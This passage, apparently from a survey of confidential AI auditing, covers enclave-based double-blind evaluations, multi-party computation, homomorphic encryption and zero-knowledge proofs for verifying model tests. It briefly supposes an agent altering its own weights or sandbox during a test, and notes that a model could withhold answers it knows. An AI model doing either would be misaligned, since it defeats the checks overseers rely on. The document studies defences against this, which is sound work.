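| Who had to be trusted | AMD and Nvidia for the chips, Microsoft and Nvidia for the attestation | Intel and Nvidia for the chips, Google for the attestation and for the code that AVERI couldn't inspect |

Unlike the 2024 trial, the 2026 trial protected real secrets, but its host was less independent. Microsoft, which hosted the enclave in 2024, supplied neither the model nor the questions, although it also ran one of the attestation services.

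### Google as developer, host and witness

Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote on behalf of Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This claim is too strong for the company as a whole, because Google wrote the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, owned the computer, and ran the services that signed and checked the attestation.

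AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm that the hashes matched. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

They argue that a cloud company could break the protection of enclaves in general only by colluding with the chip maker. This is doubtful even when the cloud company is independent, because the TEE.fail attack needs physical access but not the chip maker's help. The argument is weaker still when the cloud company is also the party that isn't supposed to see the test.

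None of this matters much if AVERI trusts Google to be honest and worries only about accidents. The enclave keeps the prompts out of the logs and backups where an ordinary interface can leave copies. The main remaining risk is that uninspected code writes a prompt into an error message that leaves the enclave. Google's engineers could check for this and tell AVERI what they found.

Using another company's cloud would make the result more convincing to outsiders and keep the prompts safer, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers, protected only by the enclave. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The owners of those tests also have the most reason to refuse an arrangement in which the company being tested vouches for the computer.

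Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is on sale to the public, so without any new technology AVERI could have sent the same harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public service and compared the answers. Large differences would suggest that someone had loaded the wrong version, or that the public service adds a filter that the enclave lacks.

Outsiders may also question the partners' independence. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, and half list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. AVERI took no payment for the trial, MINT Research reports, and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind. These ties don't make the account of the method unreliable, and the partners reported the method's main weaknesses themselves, but nobody outside the partnership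 has published a check of the system.

### A secret test can still be a poor test

Keeping the prompts secret prevents developers from training a model on them, but it doesn't ensure that the prompts are good. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so the prompts may not resemble what real users type. MLCommons also reports considerable variance in the results, partly because any set of prompts is a small sample of the possible ones.

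Secrecy makes some of these problems harder to notice, because few people can examine the reserve prompts. The prompt writers worked under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even with its own working groups. Anyone can judge the quality of the 12,000 public practice prompts, which helps a little, but readers must then assume that the reserve prompts are similar.

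The enclave could let evaluators reuse good prompts. In an ordinary test, the developer receives the questions, so a cautious evaluator would retire them afterward. If the enclave worked as intended, AVERI's prompts are still secret, and MLCommons could use them on Google's next model, or on a competitor's, and compare the scores directly.

### Larger models, internals and agents

Google describes the trial as the first of its kind for a "frontier class" model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had been generally available for more than a year when the partners announced the trial, and Google had introduced it as the fastest and cheapest in its family. It fit on a single GPU, but Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need clusters of GPUs with encrypted connections. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal information about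 a model's design.

Both trials also used the simplest kind of test, in which a model answers fixed questions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a more demanding experiment by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Pour Demain used an inspection tool from the UK's AI Security Institute to record the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight GPUs. The weights were already public, so the experiment tested whether the method was practical, but not whether two organisations would trust it with their secrets.

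The enclave slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with about 5–7% when a model simply answers requests. To produce one token, the processor has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions, so the software normally records them once and replays them with a single instruction. The inspection tool has to copy out the activations at each layer, which it can't do during a replay, so the recording is switched off and the processor sends every instruction separately. The slowdown is larger because, in an enclave, each of those instructions has to cross an encrypted connection.

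The percentages understate the full slowdown, because switching off the recording slows the model even without an enclave. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds with both the enclave and the inspection tool, almost five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave, think engineers could recover some of this time by switching off the recording only for the layers they want to inspect. Even at the slower speed, an occasional audit would be practical. Deciding how much the auditor may take away is harder, since activations and gradients reveal far more about a model than its answers do. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

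Testing AI agents would be harder than running fixed prompts or inspecting a model's internals. An agent may need to browse the web, run programs or send messages, and each connection could leak the weights or the test. The evaluator could simulate the internet inside the enclave, but that would take more work and be less realistic.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help with dangerous agents, because if a model tried to change its own weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. The enclave computes the hash they describe when the software loads, so the hash alone can't do this. They point out that if an enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the enclave had sent out its hash. To catch an agent making such changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the test.

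### The US government's agreement with OpenMined

Five months before the Gemini trial was announced, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, the models or the tests must stay confidential, using PySyft and later tools.

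NIST gives commercial secrets, data protection law and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality. It also wants tests that better predict how AI performs in real use, such as how much it raises workers' productivity, which would require sensitive workplace data. NIST intends the research to inform voluntary standards. The March announcement of these plans gave no timetable or first project.

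An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Carly Tryens of AVERI, quoted by MINT Research, argues that such rules require security and privacy but include few details on how to achieve them. A NIST standard could specify some of those details, such as who may host the enclave and how much of the code an auditor must be able to read.

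## Computing an audit result on data that stays hidden

An enclave audit relies on the chip maker and on whoever hosts the machine. Secure multi-party computation, which Estonian researchers used to link education and tax records, doesn't rely on either. The lender and the auditor each use their own ordinary computer, exchange numbers that look random, and end up with the approval gap. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, also needs no special hardware. Both methods are far slower than an enclave, which adds little to the normal running time.

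### Multiplying two secret numbers

Suppose the lender's model multiplies an applicant's income by a secret weight of 7, and the income, on a simplified scale, is 5. The auditor must not learn the 7, and the lender must not learn the 5. They do all their arithmetic modulo 101, so numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0. For example, 108 becomes 7, and −4 becomes 97.

Each side splits its secret into two shares that add up to it modulo 101. To split its weight of 7, the lender picks 60 at random, keeps it, and sends the auditor 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The auditor can't learn anything about the weight from 48, because the lender could have arrived at 48 from any weight by picking a different random number. The auditor splits the income the same way, keeping 84 and sending the lender 22.

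Addition is now easy, because each side can add its own shares without any messages. Multiplication takes some preparation. Before the audit, the two sides receive shares of three numbers, called a Beaver triple, in which the third number is the product of the other two. Here the triple is 4, 9 and 36, and neither side is told these numbers:

| Hidden number | Lender's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|
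| Weight, 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Income, 5 | 22 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 15 |
| 9 | 33 | 77 |
| 36 | 50 | 87 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of 4 from its share of the weight. The lender gets 71 and the auditor gets 33. They exchange these and add them, which gives 7 − 4 = 3.
2. Each side subtracts its share of 9 from its share of the income. The lender gets 90 and the auditor gets 7, and the sum is 5 − 9 = −4.
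3. Both sides now know 3 and −4. The product they want is (4 + 3) × (9 − 4), which multiplies out to

36 + 3·9 + (−4)·4 + 3·(−4) = 35

They calculate this on their shares, and only the lender includes the last term:

- Lender: 50 + 3·33 + (−4)·90 − 12 = −223, or 80
- Auditor: 87 + 3·77 + (−4)·15 = 258, or 56

The shares add up to 136, which is 35.

The lender knows only that the income is −4 plus a number it hasn't seen. That number is 9, but if it were 20, the income would be 16, and the lender has no reason to think any possibility is more likely than another. The auditor likewise can't work out the weight. They need a new triple for each multiplication, because if the same 9 masked two incomes, the lender could subtract one masked income from the other and learn the difference between the incomes.

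They must also keep the 35 in shares. If they revealed it, the lender could divide by 7 and find the income.

A third company can prepare the triples without seeing any data, but it must not tell either side what numbers the triples contain. The lender and the auditor can also prepare them together, using slower cryptography.

### From one product to the approval gap

To score an applicant, the two sides multiply each feature by its weight and add the shares of the results. Then they compare the score with the lender's threshold, which gives them shares of a 1 for an approval or a 0 for a rejection. They add these up for each group and reveal only the gap between the groups. With three weights and 1,000 applicants, this takes 3,000 multiplications and 1,000 comparisons. Real systems use a much larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴, so that the scores don't wrap around.

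The comparisons are the difficult part, because neither party can tell from its own share, 60 or 48, whether the hidden number is large or small. The parties commonly convert each number into shares of its binary digits and work through the digits, exchanging messages as they go. Language models also use non-linear functions, such as exponentials and division, which take many such steps. A newer technique, function secret sharing, replaces most of the messages with large single-use keys that someone prepares in advance.

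### What honesty saves

These steps don't prevent cheating. If the auditor added 10 to its final share, the result would be 45, and the lender wouldn't notice. Procedures that resist cheating have to check the calculation as it runs. An honest-but-curious lender and auditor can skip these checks.

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, measured how much this saves. They trained four models with three computers on a fast local network, and estimated the longer times from short runs:

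| Model's task | Weights | Honest-but-curious | Resistant to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 14.6 hours |
| Recognising objects in photos | 3.9 million | 15.2 hours | 5.3 days |
| Answering questions about a text | 85 million | 5.4 days | 4.2 weeks |

The computation ran five to eight times faster when the developer and auditor trusted each other. Over a simulated long-distance connection, the photo model would take 4.6 weeks with trust and 48.6 weeks without it. The lender's audit should take seconds because it only scores 1,000 applicants and doesn't train a model.

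Even the procedures that require more computation can't verify that the lender entered the right model, so the two sides still need to compare hashes.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one side do all the computing on numbers it can't read. The auditor encrypts its records and sends them to the lender, keeping the only key that can decrypt them. The lender runs its model on the encrypted records and returns an encrypted gap, which the auditor decrypts. The two sides exchange very few messages, so a slow network hardly matters.

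Computing on encrypted data is the difficult part. AI researchers mostly use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which supports addition and multiplication but gives only approximate results. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) explain in *Beyond Latency* that each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, so the computer must regularly remove it through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. The encrypted data can also be thousands of times larger than the original.

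Every operation except addition and multiplication has to be replaced by a polynomial that gives nearly the same answer. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, fitted their polynomials to the range of values they saw in sample texts, then added safety margins because other texts might produce values outside that range. The lender's threshold also has to be replaced by a polynomial, but a smooth curve can't jump from 0 to 1, so the audit could miscount applicants who score very close to the threshold.

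The auditor also has to trust the lender to run its real model, since the encryption doesn't verify this. The weights stay on the lender's computer, but exact scores could reveal them, as in a remote query. The lender should therefore return only the gap.

### How long language models take

Huang and colleagues compared both methods on the same type of GPU, using BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, sped up function secret sharing, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, spread homomorphic encryption over several GPUs. Each time below is for one pass through the model, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question but not to write a paragraph:

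| Source | Model and text length | Method | Hardware or network | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Multi-party, binary digits | Local network (0.02 ms round trip) | 9.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Multi-party, binary digits | Long distance (70 ms round trip) | 187 |
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Multi-party, function secret sharing | Local / long distance | 24 / 55 |
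| Huang and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One A6000 GPU | 149 |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One H100 GPU | 15.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Multi-party, function secret sharing | Two GPUs, no network delay added | 10.6, plus 6.6 to make the keys |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One H100 GPU | 366 |
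| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One / eight H100 GPUs | 94.5 / 25.3 |

(Huang and colleagues calculated the network delays from the number and size of the messages, and estimated part of the homomorphic time because the model didn't fit on their GPU.)

Both of Huang and colleagues' networks in the table carry one gigabyte per second, so the increase from 9.1 to 187 seconds comes entirely from waiting for messages to arrive, and corresponds to about 2,500 round trips. Chatbot customers would have to accept that delay, but an auditor has all its questions ready and can process many at once, so that they share the round trips. In batches of 128, the long-distance system handled about one text every seven seconds. At that rate, 1,000 texts would take two hours, compared with 52 hours one at a time.

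Function secret sharing needs fewer round trips but very large keys. Ma and colleagues needed 160 gigabytes of keys for one 64-token prompt, so a test with 500 prompts would use up 80 terabytes. Sending them would cost about $1,600 at the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues assume for a fast connection. Ma and colleagues treat a model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, but their method also works with secret weights, which an audit would require.

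Non-linear functions and related steps took 56% of the time in the system that Ma and colleagues set out to improve, and 42% in theirs. In homomorphic encryption, matrix multiplication can take longer than the non-linear functions. *MOAI* (2026) reports that in each layer of Llama-3-8B, the largest matrix multiplications took about 18 seconds per token, compared with 0.8 seconds for the non-linear function between them and about 1.1 seconds for each bootstrapping.

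Homomorphic encryption is improving faster. You et al. ran BERT-Base 24.5 times as fast as an earlier system had on the same type of GPU, while Ma et al. ran Llama-3.1-8B only 1.17 times as fast as their baseline. Huang et al. expect new hardware to favour homomorphic encryption as well, because processors tend to improve faster than long-distance networks.

Generating text under encryption is still very slow because a model produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the user doesn't have to stay connected. With the small version of GPT-2, the system took 77 minutes to process the prompt and another nine minutes to generate each new token. For Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping alone would take an estimated 26 minutes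 per token.

A multiple-choice test of a small language model is therefore feasible today, but a test that requires long answers is not. The largest model in these measurements has 8 billion weights, while Pour Demain used an enclave to inspect a model with 744 billion. Bicakci left both cryptographic methods out of the design for auditing grant assessments because of the computation they require, but suggested running the language model in an enclave and using cryptography to protect a smaller step, such as adding up the scores.

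### Arc: auditing a hidden decision later

Suppose several banks train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' records, and a rejected applicant later wants to know why they were rejected. The banks and the applicant can run the audit the same way, without showing each other their data. But someone might enter the wrong data, by accident or on purpose, and nobody could see that it was wrong.

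Lycklama and colleagues designed a system called Arc to prevent this. It works in three stages:

1. **Training.** Each bank publishes a short commitment that fixes its data. The system also produces a commitment to the finished model, and the participants sign the whole set.
2. **Prediction.** The applicant receives the decision and a receipt, which adds commitments to the application and the decision.
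3. **Audit.** The applicant presents the receipt, and everyone enters their original data again in hidden form. Arc checks the data against the commitments, runs the audit and gives the applicant only the result. If something doesn't match, Arc identifies who entered it.

The obvious way to check the data would be to recompute a hash, but hashes are very slow to compute on shares. Arc instead treats the secret numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial. The secrets 7 and 5, for example, become 7*x* + 5*x*². The parties pick a random *x*, calculate the polynomial's value from their shares, and check it against the commitment. At *x* = 10 the value is 570, or 65 modulo 101. If someone had changed the 5 to a 6, it would be 64. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, and with Arc's much larger modulus the chance of picking one of them is negligible. (Arc also adds a random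 number to the value, so that it reveals nothing about the data.)

For the photo model, Arc's checks added 4.2 minutes to 15.2 hours of training, while checks based on hashing added 9.8 hours. But Arc's checks on a single prediction took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, though still only a few seconds for the small models and a few minutes for the largest. The receipt is 720 bytes regardless of the model's size.

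Lycklama and colleagues ran four kinds of audit:

- **Robustness** tests whether small random changes to the input would change the decision.
- **Fairness** tests whether the model would treat similar people alike, according to a definition of "similar" that a regulator or expert provides.
- **KNN-Shapley** estimates how much each training record contributed to the decision.
- **Kernel-SHAP** estimates how much each feature, such as income, contributed.

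All four audits examine one decision at a time. The fairness audit might show that an applicant would have got the same answer with slightly different details, but it doesn't measure the difference in approval rates between groups. The fairness audit is also slow, because the system has to make a new hidden prediction for every altered copy of the application.

Banks that trust each other's honesty could catch accidental mix-ups more easily by hashing their files locally and comparing the hashes. Arc is more useful to the applicant, who may have no reason to trust the banks.

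### TRUCE: five ways to run a private test

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, built a platform that lets a developer and the owner of a secret test choose how to bring the two together. They timed three of the five options with Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

| Who runs the test | What the two sides must accept | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer sees the questions | Not timed |
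| The test's owner | The owner sees the model | Not timed |
| A third party | The third party sees both | 0.053 |
| An enclave | Both must trust the hardware | 0.054 |
| Both sides, by multi-party computation | Both must know the model's architecture | 12.27 |

The whole test had 5,153 questions. At these speeds, it would take under five minutes in the enclave and about 17.5 hours with multi-party computation, which would also send about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines. An auditor could accept a 17-hour test, but many developers would object to revealing the architecture. An enclave can keep the architecture secret too, and Trask and colleagues chose one for the Gemini trial.

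Hiding the questions also hides bad ones. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an inspector pick 100 questions at random and read them. If fewer than 95% of the questions in the test were good, the chance that all 100 would be good is less than

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

The inspection exposes those 100 questions, so the owner needs either a trustworthy inspector or enough other questions to do without them. If the inspector doesn't trust the owner, the owner can commit to every question before the inspector chooses which ones to inspect.

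### Hashmarks: publishing the questions but not the answers

Some tests don't require any joint calculation. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashes of the correct answers. The developer runs its model on its own computers, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. The weights never leave the developer, and the published test doesn't reveal answers that could teach someone how to make a weapon.

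Bricman's procedure also hides the answers from the organiser. Experts write questions and hash their own answers. They then answer each other's questions, and the organiser keeps only the questions for which the hashes match.

The weakness is that anyone can guess an answer and check it, for example by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute per answer on one processor core. Even so, someone with a list of 10,000 chemicals could try them all in a week on one core, or in ten minutes on a thousand. A language model could speed this up by putting the most likely answers first. Each hash also includes the question, so attackers can't reuse their hashes on other questions.

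The method works only for answers with a single correct spelling, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. It can't protect the lender's applicants, whose records would be in the published questions. It also can't detect a developer that lies about its score or a model that withholds correct answers it could give, and the second problem remains even if the developer is honest. The questions may also draw attention to dangerous topics.

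*DEP* (2026) avoids the guessing problem by keeping the correct answers and the scoring program on the test owner's server. The developer submits its model's answers and receives a score. An attacker therefore has no hashes to test guesses against, and the program can accept correct answers that are worded differently. However, the developer still sees the questions, and the test owner now sees the model's answers.

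## Proofs that convince people outside the audit

Suppose the lender and the auditor have finished the audit and agree on 310 approvals in group A, 260 in group B and a gap of 0.10. The regulator, the rejected applicants and any court that hears their complaints took no part in the audit. They have little reason to rely on the trust between the lender and the auditor, and they can't repeat the test without the model and the records. Before the test, the lender can publish a commitment that fixes its model. Afterwards, it can publish a proof that the result came from that model, which these outsiders can check.

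### Fixing the model before the test

A lender and an auditor who only want to catch accidental mix-ups can compare hashes. A hash that the lender publishes to the world needs more protection. The lender's model has only a few weights, so an outsider could find them by guessing, as an attacker could with the short answers in Hashmarks. A commitment prevents this by adding a long random number:

C = Commit(*m*; ρ)

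Here *m* is the secret file, ρ is the random number, and C is the short value the lender publishes. In a simple version, the lender attaches ρ to the file and hashes the result to get C. Nobody can recover the file from C (cryptographers call this "hiding"), and the lender can't later find a different file that gives the same C ("binding"). If a court ordered the lender to disclose its model, the lender would hand over *m* and ρ, and the court's expert could recompute C.

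### Proving the gap without showing the model

A commitment shows that the lender has fixed a model, but nothing about how the model behaves. For that, the lender needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The audit would go like this:

1. The lender publishes C_M, a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor picks 1,000 applicants at random from the lender's records and publishes C_R, a commitment to those records and to each applicant's group.
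3. The lender runs the model on the records and announces 310 and 260 approvals.
4. The lender's computer produces a proof that the model in C_M, run on the records in C_R, gives those two totals.
5. Anyone can check the proof with a public program, which needs only C_M, C_R, the totals and the proof.

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose such proofs for audits of financial risk models. They explain that the prover must first rewrite the whole calculation as additions and multiplications. That is easy for the applicant's score, but the lender also has to express the comparison with its threshold. Let *s* be the score, *t* the threshold, and *d* the decision, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If the scores are whole numbers, two conditions allow only the correct decision:

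*d*(1 − *d*) = 0

*d*(*s* − *t*) + (1 − *d*)(*t* − 1 − *s*) ≥ 0

With a score of 53 and a threshold of 50, only an approval satisfies the second condition, because an approval makes the left side 3 and a rejection makes it −4.

The lender's computer fills in every number in these conditions for all 1,000 applicants, encodes the numbers as polynomials and commits to them. Checking the audit then means checking whether certain polynomials are equal. As in Arc, a test at a random point will almost certainly expose a false entry. The lender can't choose a point that would hide one, because it has to calculate the point from a hash of its commitments. Extra random numbers hide the weights and the records from whoever checks the proof.

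The lender has to read the records to make the proof, so this procedure suits an audit of the lender's own customers. In the original example, the auditor holds the records and can't share them, so the two sides would have to combine commitments with secure multi-party computation, as Arc does. The proof also doesn't hide the totals it certifies, so if repeated audits could expose a customer, the lender still has to add noise to the totals and prove that it did so correctly.

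### From credit models to language models

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can prove test results for many kinds of model. It makes one proof for each prediction, and a developer can publish all the proofs with the hash of the model's weights. For a regression model with about 30 weights, each proof took 0.1 seconds to generate and was 13 kilobytes in size. At that rate, the lender could prove its decisions on 1,000 applicants in under two minutes.

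The simplest version of the bundle would be unacceptable to the lender because it contains every input and output. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that combines the results and reveals only a final figure, such as an accuracy score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to check the code that calculates the figure. Revealing only the figure also stops outsiders from looking for problems that the original test missed. For example, a published accuracy score for a face recognition model could hide much lower accuracy for some groups, which the full outputs would reveal.

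*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs to training. With its system, ZKAUDIT, the developer commits to every training example and proves, one batch at a time, that training on those examples produced the committed weights. An outsider can then send the developer an audit function, a program that takes the data and the weights and returns an answer. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof. The data and the weights stay secret, but the architecture becomes public.

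Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that checking 1,020 training images of flowers for copyright violations or for demographic balance would cost $108. Testing whether a film recommender had unfairly buried an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The copyright audit proves that a program found no training image too similar to the copyright holder's images, so outsiders must still accept the program's measure of similarity.

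Proving how a model was trained generally takes far more computation than training it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for logistic regression, a very simple model, on a 4-gigabyte dataset.

Language models are harder because of their size. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into its layers and proves each one separately. Each proof shows that the layer's committed weights turn a committed input into a committed output, which becomes the input to the next layer. Several machines can work on different layers at once, and the proofs for a 12-layer model take up only about 83 kilobytes. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 values. GPT-2 Small is 768 values wide, and its proving time of about two minutes on 12 GPUs is a projection. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives measured times for the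 GPT-2 family, using a different system on an ordinary processor.

Two systems from 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick and hides its weights, of which there are about 401 billion. Solberg (2026) compares it with *Sable*, which proves longer texts, including every word of a reply, but isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

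| Source | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Regression, 30 weights | One prediction | 0.1 s | 13 KB |
| South and colleagues | Small image classifier, 19,800 weights | One prediction | 3.1 s | 15 KB |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | One token | 46 min | 0.7 MB |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights | One training step on one image | 48–328 s | 9 KB |
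| Wang | One language-model layer, 128 values wide | One pass through the layer | 94 s | 6 KB |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small / Large, 124 / 774 million weights | 16 tokens | 104 / 526 s | Not given |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | One token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 19 MB |
| Solberg, on Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens, not zero-knowledge | 92.5 s | 141 MB |

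These times come from hardware ranging from a single processor to a top-end GPU, so they don't rank the systems fairly, but they do show how quickly the field has moved. In 2024, proving 1,000 single-token answers from nanoGPT would have taken a month on one machine. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 multiple-choice answers from a model more than a million times larger would take about two and a half hours on one GPU.

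Proofs are therefore practical today for a lender's credit model and for multiple-choice tests of some of the largest open models, but they are still too expensive for every reply of a busy chatbot. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same text, but cost only about six cents for 4,096 tokens at rented-GPU prices. An auditor can afford that for a few thousand test questions.

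Another drawback of both large systems is that they prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on GPUs gives slightly different results from run to run. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the ordinary model in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Unless the developer also gives customers the whole-number version, the proof applies to a model that is similar but not identical to the one they use.

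### Recording every step and checking a few

A developer can avoid most of this expense by recording its computation and letting the auditor check a random part of it. This approach, called commit-and-sample, is much like a financial audit in which the accountant examines some of the receipts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE that uses it for fine-tuning and for ordinary use of a model:

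1. The developer publishes a hash of the model it starts from.
2. During training, its software divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the client.
3. When training is over, the client chooses some blocks at random.
4. A secure enclave loads the saved numbers for those blocks, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The client learns only whether they match.

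The output of one block is the input to the next, so the developer can't swap in a different result between them. Each block is small enough to fit in an enclave that couldn't hold the whole model.

If a fraction *q* of the steps is wrong and the client checks *n* random ones, the chance of finding at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of the steps are wrong, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 chance of catching at least one. For the same confidence, the client needs 29 checks if 10% are wrong and about 3,000 if 0.1% are wrong. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so sampling saves the most work on long runs.

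Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples. Recording raised the training time from 63 seconds to between 74 and 86 seconds, depending on the size of the blocks, and took up 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage. Checking one block in an enclave took 21 to 76 seconds. They calculated that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of detecting a run that skipped half its training steps. But even checking 30% of the blocks would have only a 51% to 76% chance of detecting a change to a fifth of the model's weights at a single step.

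This weakness matters less if the developer is honest. Someone who accidentally trains with the wrong settings will usually get every step wrong, so a few checks will reveal it. A deliberate change to one block is harder to find, and the client would have to check nearly everything to be sure of catching it.

The enclave's processor rounds numbers slightly differently from the GPU that did the original work, so the comparison must allow small differences. Jin and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format made these differences too large for reliable checks on a model's answers, and they recommend at least 32 bits.

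Sampling convinces outsiders only if they know that nobody picked the samples to get the result they wanted. Wang suggests computing which samples to check from a hash of the published commitments, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The developer must publish the commitments first, because if it already knew which samples would be checked, it could keep errors out of them.

Proofs that check only a sample of a computation can also reveal secrets. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove the same kind of calculation for Llama-2-7B. But the faster method includes the weights along the path in the proof, so a developer with a secret model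 would reveal a few more weights with every check. AFTUNE avoids this by checking inside an enclave, though outsiders then have to trust the chip.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so the checks need neither an enclave nor visible weights. The system, which is separate from Anthropic's despite the name, also works with the ordinary arithmetic that developers use to serve customers. However, its default settings accept a response even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the default to catch a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model, which would make nearly all of the computation wrong.

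### Is the audited model the one in use?

An applicant whom the lender rejects in June wants to know whether the model that passed the audit in March made the decision. The lender may have retrained the model since, or an engineer may have loaded an old model file.

| Method | What a match shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | The developer believes it is running the audited version | Someone changes the model but not the label |
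| Commitment or hash | The two files are identical | The product also depends on things outside the file |
| Proof for a particular answer | The committed model produced that answer | It covers no other answers |
| Fingerprint from outputs | The model still behaves the same way on certain inputs | Small or rare changes go unnoticed |

A version identifier is easy to provide, and an honest developer can make it much more reliable by having software compute it as a hash of the file just loaded, so that nobody has to remember to update it. Outsiders must still trust the software to report the right file. They could instead rely on an enclave's attestation, if they trust the chip maker.

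Even a harmless correction to the weights changes their hash and breaks the link to the audit, so someone has to decide whether the new version needs another one. Hashes can also be too narrow. Song lists ways a service can change under the same name, including lower numerical precision, a different hidden prompt, a shorter limit on reasoning and a cached answer to an earlier question. An honest engineer might make any of these changes to save money without thinking of the result as a new model. Song's commitment therefore covers the number formats, hidden prompts and rules for choosing words as well as the weights. Even that may not cover a whole product. When Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, both sets of weights could have matched their hashes.

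South and colleagues suggest linking individual decisions to the audit through challenges. The lender answers each applicant immediately and keeps the input and output. If an applicant or regulator later challenges a decision, the lender has to prove that the committed model produced it. Proving this later does no harm, and the lender has to do it only for challenged decisions. Random challenges also give some assurance about the rest. If another model made 1% of the decisions, 300 random challenges would reveal this with 95% probability, by the same formula as for AFTUNE's blocks.

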